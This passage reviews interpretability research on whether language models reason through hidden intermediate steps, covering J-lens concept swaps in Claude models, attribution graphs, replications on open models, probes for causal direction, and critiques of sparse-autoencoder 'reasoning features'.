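In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang and colleagues tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models. They found substantial evidence that an indirect description of an entity makes a model recall the entity internally. The evidence that the model then uses the entity to reach the answer was weaker and varied between types of question. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found that models tend to identify the middle entity in early layers and the answer only in later ones, which may no longer hold the necessary fact. Copying an activation from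 a later layer back into an earlier one gives the model more layers to finish in. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one of the many patches tried produced the right answer.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the Dallas prompt, and manually grouped the graph's transcoder features by related meaning. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then jointly activate features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" through a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

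The two routes can therefore operate together. Suppose that the route through Texas adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. If a researcher replaces Texas with California, the two-step route adds its 3 to "Sacramento" instead, while the shortcut still adds 1 to "Austin", so the answer changes even though the shortcut still works. A successful replacement shows that the two-step route outweighs any shortcut on that prompt, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut.

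The researchers fixed the feature groups and their labels before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

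The "California" features used to replace the middle step came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" in the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar replacements worked for other places, but some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

An intervention's effect on the answer is better evidence for the graph than its effect on other features, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes some changes in later features agree with the graph by construction. The Dallas prompt was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

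### Swapping the middle step

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, tested intermediate steps on a larger set of questions. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

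The same procedure worked on middle steps that are not facts about the world.

| Task | Middle step in the J-lens | Replacement | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8 became 6 |
| Write a line to rhyme with "night" | fight | light | "coming fight" became "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | big, bigger (in English) | long, longer | The Chinese for "big" became the Chinese for "long" |
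| Repeat or switch an earlier choice of A | repeat or switch, depending on the last result | The other strategy | A became B, and B became A |

In the rhyme, the swap changed "coming" to "morning" earlier in the line, so the model's plan for the last word had influenced a word before it. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with that word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

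Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 50 two-hop questions whose middle steps are known. They chose each replacement at random from the same category and counted a success only if the model's top answer became the one implied by the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are larger models. General damage to the model's computation would be unlikely to produce the answer that fits the replacement so often. The difference between Haiku and the other two models is only eight questions, so it is weak evidence that larger models rely more on intermediate steps. Swaps that used directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often in all three models.

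### Whether the swap also changes the answer directly

A swap could succeed even if the model didn't use the middle step. Suppose the J-lens vector for "spider" contains 0.3 of the vector for "8", and the one for "ant" contains 0.3 of the vector for "6". If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and none of "ant", the swap removes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units of "8" and adds 1.2 units of "6". That alone might be enough to change the answer.

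Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing two swaps over different ranges of layers. One exchanged the middle steps, such as "spider" and "ant", and the other exchanged the answers, "8" and "6". If the middle-step swap worked only because it also partly swapped the answers, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the middle-step swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. The model therefore seems to use the middle step before it has computed the answer.

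Anthropic also published outside reviews of the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a related explanation. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for being a capital. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model could then infer in parallel from "champagne" that the answer is something French and from "capital" that it is a capital, and add the two directions, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

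On this account, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective. Nanda considers the account unlikely for Claude, because swapping the middle step was clearly more effective in the layers between that step and the answer.

### The J-space part and the remainder

The J-lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so the swaps might have missed other representations of the middle step that matter just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues represented each middle step without using the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the middle steps in the dataset.

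They split each of these vectors into a J-space part, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
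| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

Clamping holds the J-space coordinates of the middle step at their values from the normal run. Without it, later layers could read the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect depends on later layers doing this.

However, the clamp also keeps the original concept in place. If the remainder represents France while the J-space still represents China, the model receives conflicting information and may answer for China. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how much the remainder could do alone. The comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem and shows that the smaller part of the representation has more influence on the answer.

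### A chain of three results

Two-hop questions have only one hidden step, but Gurnee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 a calculation with two intermediate results, 21 and 42. The prompt was "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly completed with 49. None of the three numbers was visible in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

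A separate experiment confirmed this order without using the J-lens. To change 21 to another number v, the researchers altered the activation at one layer:

h′ = h + (average activation when the result is v − average activation when it is 21)

This changed the model's final answer to match v when they applied it around 71% of the way through the layers, but not earlier or later. The equivalent change to 42 worked at around 79%, and the change to 49 worked only in the last few layers. So each number affected the answer at the depth where the J-lens had first shown it clearly.

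The researchers then studied the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5 using an attribution graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors. The node for 42 received input from the nodes for 21 and "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "multiply" and "2" into a single operation. They tested this interpretation with swaps.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
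| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| "Doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but not the top answer |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

In the two swaps that insert 63, the model doubled it and added 7 when 63 replaced 21, but only added 7 when 63 replaced 42. Which intermediate result 63 replaced should not matter if the J-lens vector for a number only pushed the model towards saying that number. The later computation therefore uses each result according to its place in the calculation.

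The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, since 21 appears there already computed and swapping 4 or 17 has no effect. Most of the influence in the graph also passes through remainder nodes, which have no word attached. The J-lens therefore shows some of the results in the chain (variables, in Nanda's terms) but leaves out much of the computation that produces them (algorithms).

### One swap for many questions

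If a model has a common representation of France, the same swap should work for any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China.

The extended test covered four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and twelve ordered pairs of items, which makes 192 trials. The swap made the correct new answer the top prediction in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 at double strength.

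The average combines very different success rates across categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The other 34 successes were with months and animals, though swaps on animals rarely worked. In most failures the model still gave the answer for the original item, but the answer for the swapped-in item often appeared further down its ranking.

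Swaps tended to fail when the original item was only weakly present in the J-lens, as number words were. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of a number may not align with the J-lens vector for the number's name. There is thus good evidence of a shared representation for countries, but these results do not establish one for every kind of concept.

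### Middle steps that are present but not used

A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues set Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language. They then swapped that language's J-lens vector with that of another language, such as French, at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Effect of swapping Spanish for French |
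|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming an author who wrote in it | "García Márquez" became "Victor Hugo" |
| Continue the passage | It continued in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | It still detected a French sentence |

Over eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answer in essentially every trial of the first two and had little effect on the other two. The model must have relied on some other representation of the language to continue the passage, though a researcher who only read the J-lens might have concluded that it was using "Spanish".

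In another experiment, whether character counts appeared in the J-lens depended on the task. The researchers showed the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". To answer that question, the model must work out the count without stating it, and numbers appeared at more positions than when it had to state the count.

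Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is used for flexible tasks, in which any of many later computations may need the result, while more routine tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

### Removing the contents of the J-space

The swaps replace one concept at a time. To test how much Sonnet 4.5 depends on the J-space overall, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token position in a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

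Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, it changed the model's predictions much less at most positions. Where it did matter, the original model had often inferred something from the wider context, such as the nationality of the botanist after whom a species was named. The ablated model missed the inference but still wrote a plausible continuation.

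The researchers also compared performance across a set of other tasks, using the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation as a reference.

| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a given passage (SQuAD) | Two-hop questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
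| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

School mathematics problems fell in between. The ablation hurt the model's performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The model can read written steps back from the text, which would reduce the need to hold them in the J-space.

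The results for one-step recall are mixed. Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, and the paper also calls one-step recall automatic. The multiple-choice results fit this, but the trivia results do not. One difference is that a multiple-choice question supplies the answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

Naming the capital of France takes only one step, yet the answer followed the country swap in most such trials. The two results are compatible because the J-space may be able to redirect recall without being necessary for it. But they show that dependence on the J-space is not enough to identify multi-step reasoning. Translation and sonnet writing also got worse, so the J-space is not used only for chains of inference.

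The ablation also changed how several Claude models described experience. When asked to narrate their own thoughts or imagine how a person felt at a particular moment, they remained coherent but used flatter, more mechanical language. Other changes of the same size had little effect, so the shift in language was not just the result of general damage to the models.

A narrower ablation tested whether models need the J-space to avoid a concept. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 texts that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or one that the text was not describing. Ablating "France" in the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when asked for a different country, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Ablating another country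 caused a much smaller increase.

In late layers, ablating the "France" direction made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question. The direction seems to help the model exclude France in earlier layers and say it in later ones. A single label such as "France" does not distinguish these two uses.

### Limits of the lens

All 50 two-hop questions have single-token middle steps, and the basic J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. When the middle step was the multi-token word "photosynthesis", for example, the lens showed only "phot". Barez and colleagues note that a fragment like "photo" could also stand for "photoperiodism" or another word. Readouts and swaps both became much less successful as the middle step grew longer.

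Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" with vectors for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that lead up to it, then corrected for the average and spread of activations over all the passages. With these vectors, the success rate of swapping middle steps stayed roughly constant for steps of one to four tokens. The model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German when they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven.

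Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes reads out the final answer instead of an intermediate step. Swaps made with the template lens may therefore change the answer directly, so they need the same check across layers as the J-lens swaps.

Neither lens shows how concepts relate. A researcher cannot tell from a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model has represented that spiders have eight legs or merely has the three concepts active together. Swaps can reveal part of this structure, as in the arithmetic example, but only for the concepts a researcher thinks to swap.

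In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors question whether the J-space is one unified system. They accept that some representations are available for reporting and reasoning. But the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on later output, so it might pick out representations that work through unrelated mechanisms. The two-hop results don't depend on whether the J-space is unified, since a middle step can affect an answer whether or not it shares a mechanism with other concepts.

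### Replications on open models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. This should matter little, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the other lenses. Because the model was weaker, they wrote new test questions for it.

Swapping the middle step in two-hop questions had a weak effect in the expected direction, but swapping the answer always worked better. The check that had supported the two-step account in Claude therefore did not support it in this replication. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The tests with several languages succeeded, but the tests of rhyme and arithmetic failed altogether, which he thinks may be due to mistakes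 in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

Nanda still accepts the main result for Claude. He finds the arithmetic experiments especially convincing, because the averaged activations pointed to the same layers as the J-lens. He also sees no good alternative explanation for the choice between A and B, where the model had to select a strategy before a letter.

*J-Space (2026)*, an article on Hugging Face, ran a version of the spider prompt on the small open model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24 of 34, before the readout changed to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article did not swap the concept in Gemma, so the result shows that the middle step was present but not that the model used it.

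Experiments on other open models give some evidence that models use the middle steps to reach their answers. Suppressing "Texas" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and ablating R-lens directions for middle steps both changed models' answers. These interventions show that the directions affect the answer, but they do not rule out that the direction for the middle step overlaps with the direction for the answer.

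## Cause and effect, and reasoning in general

Intermediate facts such as Texas are steps in the model's own computation. A feature for cause and effect described in a text, such as frost killing the blossom, would have to activate whether the text uses "because", "so" or no connecting word.

Little published work has looked for a sparse feature for cause and effect. The most direct evidence that models represent causal relations comes from a probe on whole activations, not from sparse features. The nearest candidates among sparse features respond to sequences of events in stories. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the single feature that best recognised questions about causality seemed to fire on questions that start with "Why?". Researchers have published more on features for reasoning in general, where words like "therefore" and "wait" can make a feature look as if it tracks reasoning.

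### A probe for causal direction

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked whether a model's activations show which of two things a text presents as the cause. Each question had two versions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the prompt's last token, using questions whose answers fit common sense. They then tested it on 80 questions whose answers contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

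In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer that the text supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes/No answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The form of the question seems to explain much of this gap. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when it answered yes or no, but 98.8% when it chose between "A → B" and "B → A".

The researchers acknowledge that the labels in the main test partly matched the format of the questions, so their controls are more informative. For Qwen2.5-14B, they wrote texts in which A directly causes B, a third factor causes both, A and B are merely correlated, or a causal word contradicts the evidence. They also wrote two kinds of text that described the same observations and differed only in what happened when someone intervened. The probe was right on all 24 examples of each kind. In another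 test, it still identified direct causes after the researchers removed the causal verbs.

However, the probe depends on wording. When its training data left out both kinds of text with matching observations, the probe recognised only 8.3% of the direct causes in those texts, although the model still answered all of these cases correctly. Probes trained on one of five wordings averaged 67.2% on the other four. A direction that represented causation in general should carry over better between wordings.

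The evidence that the model uses the information is mixed. Ding and Zhang computed a direction from the differences between paired prompts and erased it in Qwen2.5-7B. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions of a question, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving the activation along the direction did not reliably change the answer. These interventions were in layer 27 of 28, where a direction may reflect the model's upcoming answer more than the causal relation behind it.

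### Sequences of events in stories

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for SAE features that become more active as a passage becomes more like a story. They used passages rated on three scales. One scale, event sequencing, measures how clearly and coherently a passage organises its events in time. They kept features whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the overall rating, then identified the scale each feature followed most closely. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, between 22% and 34% of these features followed event sequencing most closely.

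One Gemma feature, automatically labelled as relating to chronological or sequential events, correlated at 0.71 with event sequencing and at most 0.53 with the other two scales. But another Gemma feature, labelled as detecting punctuation and sentence endings, correlated at 0.86 with the overall rating. Features with nearly identical punctuation labels appeared under all three scales, so the scale a feature was assigned to is a poor guide to what it represents.

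Ablating all the selected features together raised the model's prediction error more on story-like passages than on others. The increase in error correlated with how story-like a passage was rated at 0.83 to 0.86, compared with at most 0.07 for random sets of the same size. The ablation also made the model worse at choosing a story's ending and at answering questions about stories, including some about causes. It had no comparable effect on science questions.

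The models therefore use these sets of features more for stories than for other text. But each set contains hundreds or thousands of features, and the order of events is not the same as causation. "The cock crowed and the sun rose" gives a clear order of events, but the first doesn't cause the second.

### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) used "causal" in the other sense. They wanted to find which features in GPT-2 Medium influence which others during reasoning, and to draw those influences as a graph.

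They ran the model on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each question, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens. They trained a TopK SAE on these averages, with 256 features of which 13 are active for each question. They then kept the 64 features that were active most often and looked for a matrix W that predicts each feature from the others:

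C ≈ CW

C has a row for each question and a column for each feature. Each entry of W is the weight of an arrow from one feature to another. Training minimised the prediction error and penalised large weights and loops, so that the arrows would form a sparse graph with a consistent direction. The three graphs had 226 to 260 arrows each, about 6% of the possible arrows.

To test a graph, Meherab and colleagues took the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and paired each with a random feature. They set each feature's activation to zero and measured the average change in the values W predicts for the features it points to.

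score = average of min(effect of chosen feature / max(effect of random feature, 0.001), 10)

A score of 1 means the chosen features have no more effect than random ones. The graphs averaged 5.65. Choosing features by how much their activations varied gave 3.38, and choosing the most active ones gave 2.48.

The researchers set activations to zero in the fitted equation, not in GPT-2, so the test compares W with itself and does not show that one feature influences another in the model. A feature can also score high just because it has outgoing arrows. Suppose that half of the random features have none. Their effect is zero, so the ratio for a chosen feature with an effect of 0.01 reaches the cap of 10. If the average ratio for the other half is 1.3, the score is (10 + 1.3) / 2 = 5.65, although the chosen features are barely better than random features with arrows. The researchers acknowledge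 that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, but they treat their scores as a lower bound.

The direction of an arrow is just as uncertain. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and their activations have variances of 1 and 4. Predicting either feature from the other removes a quarter of its variance, so an arrow from A to B reduces the total error by 1, while an arrow from B to A reduces it by only 0.25. Ignoring the small penalty on weights, the fitted arrow points from A to B only because B varies more. Dividing B's activations by 4 would reverse the arrow without changing anything in the language model. The features may also be correlated only because both respond to the same topic.

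Averaging over tokens makes this worse, because it discards the order in which features fire. The features also all come from layer 12, and information from that layer only reaches later layers, so none of them can influence another during a single pass through a prompt. An arrow can therefore summarise a correlation, but it cannot represent a step in the computation. The LogiQA result is another reason for caution, because its graph had the highest score, 5.77, even though the prompts contained almost no text. They were nearly empty because the dataset keeps the passages in separate fields.

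### The case for reasoning features

Some models write out long solutions before they answer, often with passages that express doubt or check earlier steps. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used the words that mark these passages to look for reasoning features in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They compared solutions by one such model, DeepSeek-R1, with reference solutions to the same problems. From the words that R1 used much more often, they chose ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration, as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" do.

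They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's output, and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds to all of them equally. A feature that responds equally to two words has an H of 0.30, which reduces its first term to 43%. This penalty removes features that respond to only one word, but a feature that responds to a range of related hesitant phrases can still score highly.

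The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. GPT-4o grouped these by how steering with each one affected the model. One group received the label "Causal Chaining, Scientific Context", but the researchers did not test its features on descriptions of cause and effect.

Steering with some of the features improved the model's results on mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over four attempts.

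| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, is a difference of only four problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues chose the features for this comparison mostly by how well they did on MATH-500, which probably inflates the results on that benchmark. Only 9 of the 46 features had improved accuracy there by at least half a point. The table compares steering only with no steering and doesn't include steering along random directions of the same strength.

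An SAE trained on the original Llama model and ordinary text contained none of the 46 features. Further SAE training on only reasoning text or only the reasoning model's activations added at most 4% of them. With both, 51% to 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. The features are therefore specific to the reasoning model, but this doesn't show whether they reflect reasoning or style. Fine-tuning also taught the model to write "wait" and "alternatively", and features for those habits would appear at the same time.

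Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes similar SAE features in DeepSeek-R1 for behaviours such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and returns to an earlier point.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, also fine-tuned on R1's output, as it solved mathematics problems in two modes. In thinking mode the model wrote out its reasoning first, and in non-thinking mode the researchers forced it to leave that part empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode and ranked features by total activation (the sum of a feature's activation over all tokens), instead of selecting them by words or by contrast.

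In thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It often fired during calculations and on phrases such as "let's see". The top feature in non-thinking mode fired mainly on mathematical notation. Each mode has its own sparse autoencoder, so the comparison doesn't show whether feature 4416 is also active in non-thinking mode.

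The researchers then suppressed each of the three most active thinking-mode features while the model wrote its reasoning.

| Change in the output | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | +34 | −19 | −4 |
| Formulas in mathematical notation, per 1,000 tokens | −40 | −35 | −30 |
| Length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of distinct words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

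The model also almost never put its final answer in the required box. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more.

A simpler explanation is that removing these features damages the model in general. Ranking by total activation favours features that are strongly active almost everywhere, and removing any large part of the activation could make a model repeat itself. The published comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include random features of similar strength. It also doesn't measure how often the answers were correct. The opposite effects on words such as "wait" suggest that the features do different things, but not that any of them represents reasoning.

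### Injecting cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove the label "reasoning" instead of collecting more examples that fit it. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains words or phrases associated with reasoning.
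- It keeps firing when a paraphrase changes the wording and style but preserves the reasoning.

They chose candidate features by comparing two groups of texts. One group came from written-out solutions to hard mathematics problems, or from a set of general questions with written-out reasoning. The other came from ordinary web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in it, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between the groups.

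For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the text. A candidate counted as responding if its best method raised Cohen's d by at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect.

Candidates that did not respond went on to a second test with specially written counterexamples. The researchers tested at most 20 candidates per configuration (a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method). The table covers all 22 configurations.

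| Configurations | Candidates that responded to injected tokens | Other candidates tested with counterexamples | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 main ones (two Gemma 3 models and the R1-based Llama) | 45–90% | 248 | 0 |
| 6 with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 43–83% | 117 | 0 |
| 2 with other ranking methods | 95–96% | 9 | 0 |

Across the main configurations, 1,036 of the 1,400 candidates responded to the injected words, 614 of them with a d of at least 0.8. In the configuration with the fewest responses, the candidates' average activation was 417 on web text and 558 on reasoning text. Injecting the words into the web text raised its average to 550, closing 94% of the gap.

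Ma and colleagues used the same R1-based Llama and SAE as Galichin and colleagues. Between 59% and 77% of its candidates responded to injected tokens, and none of the 40 others they tested passed. This isn't a direct test of the 46 features, because Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by contrast and not by ReasonScore.

The two reasoning datasets also produced mostly different candidate features. For the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 shared only 11 to 32. Unlike features for the vocabulary of mathematics, features for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

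### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For the second test, the language model Gemini 3 Pro received examples of texts that activated a feature and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should keep their meaning but not activate the feature.

If a feature's highest activation on reasoning text was 100, the first kind of text had to raise its activation above 50, and the second had to keep it below 5. The language model tried five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had met their threshold.

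One Gemma 3 4B feature fired on a solution to an arithmetic problem about stickers. Gemini's proposed explanation was that the feature detects first-person accounts with words such as "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature also fired strongly on a text that used those words to describe stocking a break room with coffee. It did not fire on a paraphrase of the sticker solution that still subtracted 4 from 7 but dropped the first person, so it seems to respond to a style of writing.

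Other counterexamples are less convincing. Some of the supposed non-reasoning texts describe how to reach a goal, such as crossing a glacier without falling, which is arguably practical reasoning. Some paraphrases replace worked steps with a summary. One feature stayed inactive on a paraphrase that praised shortcuts for multiplication without carrying any of them out, but a feature that tracked reasoning might also stay inactive there.

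Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison with features whose meaning is well established, such as a feature for French. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many good features would survive up to 50 attempts to find each kind of counterexample.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn features for cue words more easily than features for reasoning. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

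h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction for a cue that many reasoning texts share, such as "wait". The vector g is random and stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It spreads evenly over n other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains v and these n directions, all at right angles to one another, so it could reconstruct h perfectly.

The SAE's L1 penalty prevents this. With a penalty of weight λ, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and removes those smaller than λ/2. A cue of strength 1 easily survives a cut of 0.25. The second part of the activation may have the same total strength, but it consists of many small coordinates, most of which fall below the cut. The theorem limits how much of its energy, or squared length, can survive:

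surviving share ≤ 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. If λ/b = 0.5 and n = 25, then u = 0.5 × 5 / 2 = 1.25. The curve's height there is 0.183, so the limit is 2 × 0.183 / 1.25 = 0.29, or 29%. With n = 100, u is 2.5, the height is 0.0175 and the limit is 1.4%.

The formula in the paper's proof also gives the exact values. The table uses a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5.

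| Part of the activation | Typical size of a coordinate | Coordinates set to zero | Theorem's limit on surviving energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, 1 direction | 1 | None | — | 56% |
| Varying part, 25 directions | 0.2 | 79% | 29% | 8.5% |
| Varying part, 100 directions | 0.1 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 0.24% |

A second theorem shows a similar loss for TopK SAEs, because keeping a few coordinates captures little of something spread over many.

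The result depends on the assumption that different pieces of reasoning share nothing except the cue. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, that direction would be a single strong coordinate, and the SAE would retain it as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but not that language models represent reasoning this way. Ma and colleagues describe its value as motivational.

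### What remains possible

Steering and injection give different results because they test different claims. A feature for "wait" could improve a model's answers by making it more likely to stop and check its work, even though "reasoning" would be the wrong label for it. Ma and colleagues therefore don't regard steering as good evidence for or against that label. In their small test, amplifying three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B never improved accuracy, and lowered it on GPQA Diamond by as much as 24 points.

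Under their strict definition, a feature that fires on reasoning but also responds slightly to "therefore" would fail, even though the word is evidence of an argument. The results also apply only to single features, so a group of features could track reasoning even if each one fails on its own. Finally, the results cover only candidates found by contrasting different kinds of text. Comparing mathematics with web text favours features for mathematical vocabulary, and taking the highest activation in a text favours features that fire briefly on one word. A feature that stays moderately active throughout an argument might never be selected as a candidate.

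Single tokens may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* argues that most SAEs are too fine-grained to capture the direction of a reasoning step, and trains an SAE on whole steps instead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) treats 128 tokens as one unit and compares reasoning passages with matched controls. Larger units reduce the influence of any one word, but a passage full of hesitant phrases could still produce misleading results.

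### A test for a cause-effect feature

A researcher could test any candidate feature for cause and effect in the same way, by comparing its activation on short texts that vary the causal relation independently of the word "because" and the order of events.

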